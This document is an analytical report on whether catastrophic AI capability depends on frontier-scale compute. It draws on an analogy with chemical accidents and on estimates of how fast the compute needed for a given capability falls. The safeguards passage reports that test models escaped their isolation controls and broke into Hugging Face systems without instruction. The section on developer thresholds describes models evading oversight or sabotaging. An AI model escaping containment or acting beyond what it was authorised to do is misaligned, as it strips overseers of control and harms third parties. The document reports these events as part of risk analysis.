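# Whether catastrophic AI capability requires frontier-scale resources

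## What counts as catastrophic capability, and what are frontier-scale resources?

In debates about AI, a catastrophic capability is an ability that could cause, or decisively help cause, mass death, the failure of vital systems or a lasting loss of human control. The most capable general-purpose models at any time, called frontier models, come from a few companies with very large computing budgets, and much of AI safety policy concentrates on those companies. This focus makes sense if a dangerous model has to be expensive, but less sense if a small firm, or a small group using somebody else's model, could do the same damage. Small firms do cause disasters in the chemical industry, because the hazard depends on the reaction and the quantity stored. Whether the same is true of AI depends on what a model costs to make, copy and use.

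### How developers make and run a model

A language model is a long series of calculations that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these weights. The model predicts each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode a working knowledge of grammar, programming and a good deal of biology. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, then turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, uses software tools and declines certain requests.

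The finished weights are stored as a file. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and sells access, while the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download it.

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb estimates this as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition (2 FLOP), and calculating how to adjust it takes about 4 more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that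 fraction counts. The rule also leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

Denain and Wu (2026) convert FLOP into money in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. They divide the total FLOP by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent. Their standard chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. They assume that ordinary training achieves 15 to 35% of that peak, and they put the rent at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those figures, the run in the example costs between $7 million and $34 million.

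Running the finished model needs only the 2 FLOP per weight per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, one thirty-billionth of the training run. But an AI agent that works for days, or ten thousand agents running at once, will use a great many tokens.

### What developers treat as catastrophic

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Many impressive skills don't meet this definition. The large developers have defined named capability levels based on roughly this idea, and they plan stronger protections for models that reach them.

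The levels for biology are the most specific about who gets the help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two. A model reaches the lower level if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher level concerns novel weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model in place of a specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from the few hundred in the world. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single critical level here, for a model that gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift (help beyond their other means) to add expected harm "at severe scale". A newer warning level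 below it covers significant but not severe harm.

OpenAI has the sharpest definition of catastrophic capability for cyberattack. Its *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In each area, it distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open unprecedented ones. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cyber if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the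 Critical definition.

Loss of control is harder to define, and the companies look at both sabotage and automated research. Anthropic describes systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Google tracks whether a model understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model undermining human control. Automated research counts as a catastrophic capability because a system that speeds up AI research enough could quickly bring on all the other dangers. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation.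 Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on one of its newest models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components were becoming automated.

The companies set all these levels themselves, and they change them. Anthropic revised its definition for novel weapons in May 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in August OpenAI was rewriting its whole framework.

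### Capability and willingness

The levels describe what a model can do, whereas safeguards affect what it will do for a given user. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists the main kinds of safeguard: training the model to behave as intended, sealing it off in a test environment, blocking dangerous requests and monitoring use. Capability can remain when behavior changes. For example, a model that refuses to discuss a pathogen may still hold the knowledge in its weights.

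Developers who want to measure a model's capability turn its safeguards down, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. OpenAI did this in the cybersecurity tests it disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, although nobody had instructed them to attack it.

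The distinction matters most once people outside the developer have the weights. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover copies run elsewhere. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but Google warns that releasing the weights, or letting someone tamper with them, may allow people to remove any safeguards and access the model's critical capabilities.

### Frontier scale in late 2026

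The best public figures on who has how much compute are estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers and counts all the compute they use for research, training and serving customers, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 (median estimate) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
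| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

With a million such chips, a developer could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. Spending has grown accordingly. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

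A single training run costs much less than that. The most expensive run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to estimates from Epoch's database that Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*. The largest run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly eighty times the worked example above. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 dates from mid-2025 and few developers disclose such figures, so the largest run is probably bigger by now.

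These five companies together probably used less than half of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, and cloud companies rent out a good deal of the rest. But matching one of the leaders is difficult. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

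"Frontier" is also a relative term. Epoch AI defines frontier models in one of its datasets as those among the five largest by training compute when they were released, so there is always a frontier of about the same size. If record training compute grows fivefold a year, a run that matches the record today will be a fifth of the record in a year and a twenty-fifth in two. Companies' total resources fall behind in the same way. OpenAI had about 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, which a year later would have put it well behind the fifth-placed developer in the table.

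The danger levels stay fixed as the frontier moves. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic suggests, for novel weapons, a world with only the best models of 2023. A model that reaches one of these danger levels in 2026 would still reach it in 2029, when its training run may look small. Whether a capability requires frontier-scale resources therefore depends on the date, and the answer can be yes at first and no a few years later.

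### Three different costs

It also matters whose bill one is looking at. This report keeps three costs apart.

The cost of first creation is what a developer spends to reach a capability nobody has reached before. Most of it goes on finding out what works. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that, or 9.6% in their more precise estimate, went on the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

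The cost of later reproduction is what a follower pays to build a model with the same capability. A follower who already knows what works can skip much of the exploration and might pay a fraction of the original price. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent $141 million and $216 million respectively on research compute over roughly a year. If followers explore less, final training runs should take up a larger share of their spending. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax, which fits, but 12.3% at Z.ai, which is close to OpenAI's. The MiniMax figure also depends on the company's video models, and Denain and Wu could only place the training cost of one of these between $5 million and $51 million. Without the video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu call the evidence, which covers only three companies, inconclusive.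 The saving is plausible, but its size can't be established from these accounts.

The cost of acquisition and use falls on someone who, instead of training a model from scratch, downloads an open-weight model, pays for an account with a closed one, or steals the weights. Their computing cost is the cost of running the model. Epoch AI finds that, for a fixed level of performance, this cost has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. They must also get around the safeguards and supply whatever skills, materials and access the model cannot, which mostly takes resources other than computing.

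The same capability might cost billions of dollars to discover, hundreds of millions to rebuild, and nothing to download.

### Two positions

Some people argue that dangerous capabilities spread quickly and cheaply beyond their original developers, because researchers publish methods, rivals train on a model's answers, companies release weights, and thieves steal them. Those who obtain a capability in these ways don't have to pay to create it from scratch. On this view, the size of the original developer determines when a capability appears but has little bearing on who has it a year or two later. The important measure is therefore the capability lag, the delay before an open-weight model matches a closed one. OpenAI takes something like this view of cyberattacks. In its October 2026 proposals, it describes the present as a brief "defender's window" and urges governments to help fix weaknesses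 before offensive capabilities become widely available. Google also accounts for spread in its own rules. If other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, it considers the marginal risk of releasing its own model to be probably low.

Others hold that the most dangerous capabilities stay with a few large developers. In their view, followers only reach the level the leaders have already passed, and by then software makers and governments have had time to prepare with better models of their own. The most dangerous levels may also require a lot of hardware even after the weights exist. Google argues for guarding a model that could automate AI research because it might quickly bring an actor "with adequate computational resources" to far greater capabilities. Few actors have such resources. At the level below full automation, Google expects the speed-up to come from systems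 of models built into a company's workflows, which would make stolen weights less useful by themselves. People who hold this view tend to favour rules aimed at the largest developers, including legal compute thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for complying with such laws, depends on these thresholds.

The disagreement is partly about forecasts of cost and partly about whether harm depends on a model's absolute capability or on its lead over defences. The answer to the second question may differ between dangers. Google recommends the same level of security for weights that pass its biological and cyber thresholds, but for different reasons. It worries that defences against some biological and chemical threats are hard to build, so a leak could be highly damaging whenever it happens. By contrast, it expects automated defence and social adaptation to reduce some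 of the harm from cyberattacks. A cyber capability that would be devastating this year might be a nuisance once models of the same class have found and fixed the vulnerabilities in the world's software.

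## Does the size of a chemical firm limit the harm it can do?

Chemical accidents are a good test of whether a company must be large to be dangerous. Investigators have documented them in detail, the companies involved range from firms with a dozen employees to multinationals, and regulators have spent about forty years deciding which sites need monitoring.

### A company with twelve employees

T2 Laboratories, a gasoline additive maker in Jacksonville, Florida, had 12 employees when its reactor exploded on December 19, 2007. A chemical engineer and a chemist had founded the company in 1996 to blend solvents. The fullest account of the explosion is *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), by the Chemical Safety Board, a US federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

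The Ethyl Corporation developed T2's product, an additive known as MCMT, in the late 1950s. T2's chemist used old patents and about 110 trial batches in a one-liter reactor to work out how to make it. Investors helped pay for a full-scale plant, but money was still short, so T2 bought and refurbished a used 2,450-gallon reactor built in 1962. Neither owner had worked with reactive chemical processes before.

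The accident happened in the first of three production steps. Workers sealed blocks of sodium metal in the reactor with an organic compound and a solvent called diglyme, then heated the mixture. At 210°F, when the sodium had melted, the operator started the mixer. The sodium reacted with the organic compound, producing hydrogen and heat. At about 300°F the operator could turn off the heating because the reaction gave off enough heat to keep warming the mixture. At about 360°F the operator began injecting water into a jacket around the reactor, where it boiled and carried heat away.

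A reaction like this runs away when it produces heat faster than the cooling removes it. Hotter chemicals react faster and produce still more heat. The cooling failed on December 19, during the 175th batch. The Board could not establish which part failed, but one stuck valve or blocked pipe would have been enough, since there was no backup the operator could use immediately. A second reaction, between the sodium and the solvent, began above 390°F. When the Board reproduced the recipe in a laboratory, this second reaction raised the temperature by 2,340°F a minute and burst the test cells.

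The owners probably didn't know about the second reaction. Their chemist's trials had never gone above 380°F. The one-liter reactor had also needed no cooling, because a small vessel has a lot of surface for its volume and loses heat easily. At full scale, three of the first ten batches overheated unexpectedly. T2 adjusted the recipe, and in 2005 it increased the batch size by a third without any recorded analysis of the risk. One of its consultants had said it needed a formal hazard study, but the Board found no evidence that T2 ever did one. The reactor's emergency vent was set to open at 400 pounds per square inch. If it had been set to open at 75, it would probably have relieved the first reaction before the second could start.

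The operator reported a cooling problem at 1:23 pm. Ten minutes later the reactor burst with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including one of the owners, and injured 32, 28 of whom did not work for T2. Debris landed up to a mile away. The blast destroyed a trucking company's office trailer 250 feet from the reactor, but the staff had gone home shortly before because of the coming holiday.

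A firm can cause a worse accident without running any reaction. The locally owned West Fertilizer Company stored and distributed fertilizer in the small town of West, Texas. On April 17, 2013, a fire heated its stock of ammonium nitrate, and about thirty tons exploded (Chemical Safety Board statement, 2016). The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people (Chemical Safety Board, *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion*, 2016). The Board attributed the severity partly to how close the site was to homes and other buildings. Three years later, the Texas Tribune (2016) reported the Board's finding that 83% of the 40 Texas sites still storing this kind of fertilizer were within a quarter mile of a residence.

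### How often known reactions kill people

The Chemical Safety Board had studied accidents like T2's five years before that explosion. Its *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) collected 167 serious US incidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people, and nearly 50 of the 167 affected the public through injuries, evacuations or orders to stay indoors.

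In over 90% of these accidents, published literature already described the hazard. In 1999, Concept Sciences, in Pennsylvania, was producing its first full-scale batch of a hydroxylamine solution when the chemical exploded and killed five people, one of them at a neighboring business. The company knew that hydroxylamine could explode but had not properly evaluated the danger when it designed the process.

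The study doesn't show that small firms are more dangerous than large ones. The Board warned that its data were too limited to support conclusions about rates or trends, and its list of the deadliest incidents includes very different kinds of firms. ARCO Chemical tops the list with 17 deaths in Texas in 1990. Bastian Plating of Auburn, Indiana, had four deaths, and Shell, Merck, BP Amoco and the little-known Plastifax of Gulfport, Mississippi, had three each.

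### Rules based on substance and quantity

Two federal programs, both created after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, are meant to prevent such accidents. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992. The standard lists 131 toxic or reactive chemicals and sets a threshold quantity for each. It also covers any process with at least 10,000 pounds of flammable liquids or gases in one place. An employer whose process reaches a threshold must analyze its hazards, write operating procedures, train staff and review proposed changes.

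The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) protects communities around chemical sites through its Risk Management Program, which covers 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances. Sites that hold more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance must prepare for emergencies and estimate how far a worst-case release would travel. *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule* (Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues, 2007) explains that the thresholds run from 500 to 20,000 pounds and are lower for more hazardous chemicals. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), EPA proposed to drop or soften many duties it added in 2024, but the program would still apply to sites above these thresholds. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane (2026) expected a final rule later in the year.

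The European Union's Seveso directive, named after an Italian town contaminated by a dioxin release in 1976, sets two quantity thresholds for each substance. A site that exceeds the lower one must notify the authorities and adopt an accident-prevention policy. A site that exceeds the higher one must also produce a detailed safety report and an internal emergency plan. The directive covers both named chemicals and broad hazard categories, such as acutely toxic substances.

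None of these triggers depends on how many people a firm employs or what it earns. A twelve-person company with enough chlorine has the same basic duties as a multinational with the same amount, and the multinational has no such duties for an office building. A trigger based on firm size would have exempted T2.

The substance-based rules also exempted T2. It used no chemical on OSHA's list, and OSHA's tests found that the reactor mixture did not meet the agency's definition of a flammable liquid. Nothing T2 used or made was on EPA's list either. T2 did have general workplace duties, such as labeling chemicals and training staff about them. A third federal law also required it to report extremely hazardous substances to local emergency planners. T2's reports omitted one of these, MCMT, probably through a consultant's oversight. The fire department had practiced for a sodium emergency at the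 site, but the reports gave it no warning about MCMT. Federal rules also fell short at West. AIHA's *CSB* (2016) summarizes the Board's finding that neither EPA nor OSHA adequately addressed fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate.

These were common gaps. Over half of the 167 incidents in the 2002 study involved chemicals outside the federal process safety rules:

| Were the chemicals covered? | OSHA process safety rules | EPA risk management rules |
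|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 20% |
| No | 50% | 60% |
| Could not be determined | 20% | 20% |

The Chemical Safety Board concluded that no list of individual chemicals would be adequate, because the danger often comes from a combination of chemicals or from the temperature and pressure of a particular process. It asked OSHA to cover such hazards. In a letter, the Chemical Safety Board (2022) described this as its oldest open recommendation to OSHA. When labor unions asked for broader coverage in the 1990s, two industry associations replied that much of the extra cost would fall on small businesses and that the benefits would be minimal.

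Thresholds also change what companies do. The number of sites registered with EPA's program fell from 15,145 in 1999–2000 to 12,065 in 2004–2005. Kleindorfer and colleagues attribute much of this drop to owners who reduced or diluted their stocks until they fell below the threshold. Others switched to safer materials, for example by replacing chlorine gas in water treatment. But some sites that should have registered may not have done so, and the researchers caution against reading the whole decline as a drop in danger.

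### Do larger sites have more accidents?

The best statistical evidence suggests that size matters. In *The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice* (2003), Elliott, Kleindorfer and Lowe analyzed five years of accident reports from sites in EPA's program. Among sites with fewer than 10 employees, under 3% had a reportable accident in that period. The figure rose to nearly 30% for sites with 1,000 employees and then leveled off.

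The chance of an accident rose even more steeply with the number and quantity of chemicals on site. The researchers scored each site by adding up log₂(q/T) over all its chemicals, where q is a chemical's maximum quantity and T is its regulatory threshold. One chemical at 32 times its threshold scores 5, and so do two chemicals at four and eight times theirs (2 + 3). Each doubling of one chemical's quantity adds one point. Sites scoring below 5 had less than a 4% chance of an accident, those scoring 50 to 150 had about a 40% chance, and those scoring 300 to 400 were close to certain to have one.

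So a large chemical complex is more dangerous to live near than a small plant, but the same work may be no safer when small plants do it. Among a hundred nine-person plants, each with a risk just under 3%, we would expect almost three to have an accident. One plant with 1,000 employees has a 30% chance of having at least one. This comparison ignores how severe the accidents are, and the true figure for small plants may be well below 3%. A more important limitation here is that the program only includes sites with more than a threshold quantity of a listed chemical, so the statistics leave out companies like T2.

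The size of the parent company has a different effect from the size of the site. Kleindorfer and colleagues studied 2,023 sites belonging to 306 companies with public accounts. After adjusting for the number of employees on site and the chemical hazard, they found that each additional billion dollars of company sales was associated with a 1.9% lower risk of an accident and a 2.6% lower risk of an injury. They suggest that companies with large sales take more care because they have more to lose from a disruption. Doubling a company's debt relative to its equity was associated with a 12.2% higher risk of injury. These are correlations among companies much larger than T2, but they suggest that, for a given hazard, a site with a big owner is if anything slightly safer.

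Bhopal, the only accident described here that caused mass death, is the strongest case for worrying about large companies. In December 1984, about 40 metric tons of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a plant in Bhopal, India. It killed an estimated 2,000 people within a short time, according to the Chemical Safety Board. The plant was right next to crowded neighborhoods and belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, a large American company.

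But a small firm could have held the quantity released at Bhopal. At West, a local business held the thirty tons that exploded, or about 27 metric tons. Bhopal killed more than a hundred times as many people as West because the substance was a poison that drifted as a gas and because so many people lived in its path. In 1995, corrosive vapors released from one railroad tank car at a chemical plant in Bogalusa, Louisiana, led local hospitals to treat more than 4,700 people.

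The harm a chemical firm can do depends on the substance, the quantity in one place, how well the firm contains it, and who lives nearby. The firm's size doesn't set an upper limit on the harm, but it has an indirect influence because big firms tend to hold more of the substance and may contain it a little better.

### The counterparts in AI

Each of these factors has a rough equivalent in AI, and each suggests something that ought to be true if the analogy holds.

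| In chemistry | In AI | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Substance and process conditions | What a model can do, including after fine-tuning and with software tools | Some models that seem harmless alone are dangerous in combination with tools or further training |
| Quantity in one place | How many copies someone can run, and for how long | The same model does more damage in the hands of someone with more computing |
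| Containment | Safeguards, isolated test environments and protection of the weights | Serious accidents often follow from cheap omissions, at small and large developers alike |
| People nearby | Systems and people exposed to the harm, and the defences they have | The same capability does far more harm where software is unpatched or medical countermeasures are lacking |
| Size of the firm | The developer's compute, money and staff | Large developers have more incidents in total, but a small one with an equally capable model can do comparable harm |

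The last prediction bears most directly on frontier-scale resources. It could fail if a model could cause a catastrophe only while running on, say, hundreds of thousands of chips. Such a model would resemble a substance that is harmless except in amounts no small company could store, and the size of the firm would be a reasonable guide to the danger. This may be true of some AI capabilities but not others.

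T2's history also suggests how a developer could miss a danger while testing for it. The chemist's trials stopped ten degrees short of the temperature at which the second reaction began. An AI developer that tests a model with few attempts, a small computing budget or no tools may likewise fail to reach the conditions in which a dangerous capability appears. A small developer is probably more prone to this mistake, because thorough testing takes money and specialists. Others may well have already described the hazards it overlooks.

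If the analogy holds for regulation, any list of dangerous models or skills will have gaps, as the chemical lists did, and developers will keep their work just below any numerical threshold. Some AI laws set their thresholds by training compute or company revenue, neither of which measures hazard as directly as pounds of chlorine do.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Chemicals are used up when they react. The ammonium nitrate that exploded at West could not explode again, and each batch at T2 took about 48 hours and a fresh pallet of sodium. Running a model does not use up its weights, and anyone who has them can copy them for almost nothing. Chemical regulators count the amount stored at one site, but that measure means little for weights because one stolen or published copy can become thousands. Computing remains scarce, since every running copy needs chips, so the closest equivalent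 to a chemical stockpile is the hardware a person can use to run the model.

Distance also protects people from chemicals. The explosion at T2 broke windows up to 1,700 feet away, and even the gas at Bhopal affected only one city. Planners can keep houses away from a fertilizer store, but distance offers no such protection against a contagious pathogen or an attack on software installed all over the world. It helps somewhat that defences can also travel, since a software company can send a repair to millions of computers. But the worst case from AI is still much larger than in chemistry, and it depends less on where the developer is.

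These were also industrial accidents, which the people running a plant have good reason to prevent, since they can be among the dead. T2's co-owner died in the control room. Much of the concern about AI involves people who want to cause harm, and they would lack the caution that seems to make larger chemical companies a little safer. Accident rates can't show how many such people there are or how competent they would be.

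These differences mostly make a small actor with a capable model more worrying than a small chemical firm, but the cost of getting started is a reason to worry less. T2 needed no large research budget because another company had discovered the reaction decades earlier and the patents were public. One chemist could reproduce it in a one-liter reactor, given enough time. Published AI methods don't help a small company as much, because a developer that knows exactly how others trained a frontier model still has to pay for the training run. A group that downloads or steals finished weights is more comparable to T2. For anyone who has to train a model from scratch, budget remains a barrier as long as training stays expensive.

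## How fast does the computing needed for a given capability fall?

A training run that a small developer can't afford today may be affordable in a few years, because chips get cheaper and developers learn to get more out of each calculation. The computing a dollar buys has doubled fairly steadily, about every two years. The gains from using each calculation better are faster and much harder to measure. Researchers call them gains in algorithmic efficiency, which is the capability a developer gets from a unit of training compute, given the methods and data used.

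Researchers measure how much a new training method reduces the compute needed by comparing it with an old one. If the old method, A, reaches some level of performance with compute C, and the new method, A′, reaches the same level with C/f(C), then the factor f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. For example, if A needs 10²⁴ FLOP and A′ needs 2 × 10²³, the gain is five. The gain may depend on C. A method that saves half the compute in a small run might save nine-tenths in a large one, and researchers call such a method a scale-dependent improvement.

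### Who benefits when training gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes training as converting money into compute and then compute into performance. Hardware prices determine how much compute a developer's money buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance that compute yields. As hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get more efficient, the same money buys more performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

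When training gets cheaper, more people can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect). Everyone can also reach higher performance on the same budget (the performance effect), and the largest spenders use this gain to reach levels nobody has reached before.

Suppose a dangerous skill appears once models pass a certain level of performance. At first nobody can afford to train a model that good. As improvements lower the cost, the largest spender can afford it first, then a mid-sized company, and then an individual. By then the largest spender has a much better model. On this account, dangerous capabilities appear first at the biggest developers and spread later, which gives those developers and governments some time to prepare.

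Pilz and colleagues add several complications. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader in that field has little room to improve and everybody else catches up. In most of AI, though, the leaders spend more every year and publish less about their methods than they used to, which makes it harder for followers to catch up. A better model also doesn't always protect against a worse one. Even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one.

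### Estimates from three-fold to sixty-fold a year

How much time there is to prepare depends on how fast the compute requirement falls, and the published estimates are very far apart.

The best-known estimate is now mainly of historical interest. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analyzed how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next token in Wikipedia articles or in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. They fitted an equation in which prediction error falls as a model gets more parameters and more training text, and in which parameters and tokens become more effective each year. The compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. That is a reduction of a little under three-fold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

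This estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which have contributed a great deal since. Prediction error, which reflects how well a model guesses the next word, also does not directly measure the dangerous capabilities people worry about.

Aaron Scher took a more direct approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher used an index that averages ten benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. For each score on the index, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, to estimate how fast the requirement fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted mean of these estimates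 was a fall of nearly 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese Qwen family, released seven and a half months apart. The later one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. It had the advantage of writing out long chains of reasoning before answering, which shifted some of the computing from training to use. But the two base models, before fine-tuning or reasoning training, were also about equally good, so the saving in training compute is large even without that advantage.

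The main problem with this method is that each line passes through only a handful of models, so one unusual model can greatly change its slope. At one score, the line implied that the compute needed fell 30,000-fold a year. Anson Ho, joint first author of the 2024 study, gives another example in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A five-fold fall in a month is a yearly rate of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold. No discovery that month cut the compute needed five-fold, and Grok 4 was probably just trained with more compute than its performance required.

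Critics also point out that newer developers train with popular benchmarks in mind, which makes their models look better than they are. Outsiders can also only guess the training compute of most closed models. Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which one critic considered especially wasteful of compute. The weighted mean dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The headline figure of 60-fold is therefore fragile, but the finding that the compute followers need to catch up falls much faster than three-fold a year holds up better.

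Ho now takes a middle position, speaking personally rather than for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, is that the computing needed falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho considers the evidence "pretty shoddy". For example, the statistical studies assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, and dropping that assumption could make some estimates several times slower. Comparisons between individual models do support a fast rate. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and does far better on exam questions, which works out at 2- to 5-fold a year. Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, has no later estimate of the overall rate.

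The cost of using a model falls as well. *The Price of Progress* (2025) compares the cost of running whole benchmarks, which accounts for newer models writing longer answers, and finds that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. About 3-fold of that came from better algorithms and the rest from cheaper hardware and competition. These savings help people who already have a model but don't reduce the cost of training one.

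### Gains that only large training runs get

A fast average rate helps small developers only if they share in it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where the 22,000-fold gain came from and concludes that most of it was available only to people with a lot of compute.

The first experiments were ablations, which change one component of a model at a time and measure how much more compute it then needs to do equally well. The components included how the model tracks word order, how it keeps its internal numbers in a stable range, and the procedure that adjusts its weights. Most changes gave an efficiency gain of less than two-fold. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the designs of the early 2010s, but a model with all the changes improved only 7.9-fold because the gains overlapped.

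Some advances were too difficult to test this way, so the researchers took figures from other studies: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, 3-fold for better training data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined gain is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76-fold. A decade of progress therefore comes to less than 100-fold at small scale, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 unaccounted for.

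To find it, they trained two kinds of model at a range of sizes. LSTMs, the standard design before 2017, process text one token at a time and keep a running memory. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, can access every earlier token directly. Each kind has some error that no amount of training removes, and the rest shrinks as compute, C, grows. This reducible error shrank in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformers and C^−0.067 for the LSTMs.

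Because of that small difference in exponents, the Transformer's advantage on the fitted curves nearly doubles with every ten-fold increase in compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By contrast, a Transformer with modern components improved at almost the same rate as compute grew as one with 2017 components, so the later refinements helped about equally at every size tested.

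The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a compute budget between parameters and training text. Many followed a 2020 rule, named after its lead author Kaplan, that put most of any increase into parameters. In 2022 researchers working on a model called Chinchilla showed that the two should grow together. Following the Kaplan rule wastes little in a small run but most of the budget in a very large one.

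Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that size, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360-fold, within a factor of seven of the original 22,000. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, the two scale-dependent changes (Transformers and Chinchilla) account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total.

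The reconstruction depends on a long extrapolation. The models that the researchers trained had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a 100-billion-parameter model. Ho describes the step from these runs to frontier scale as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". In the researchers' own sensitivity test, making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, with the curves fixed to match the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, puts the total gain anywhere from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning transformed the field, and includes no experiments on data.

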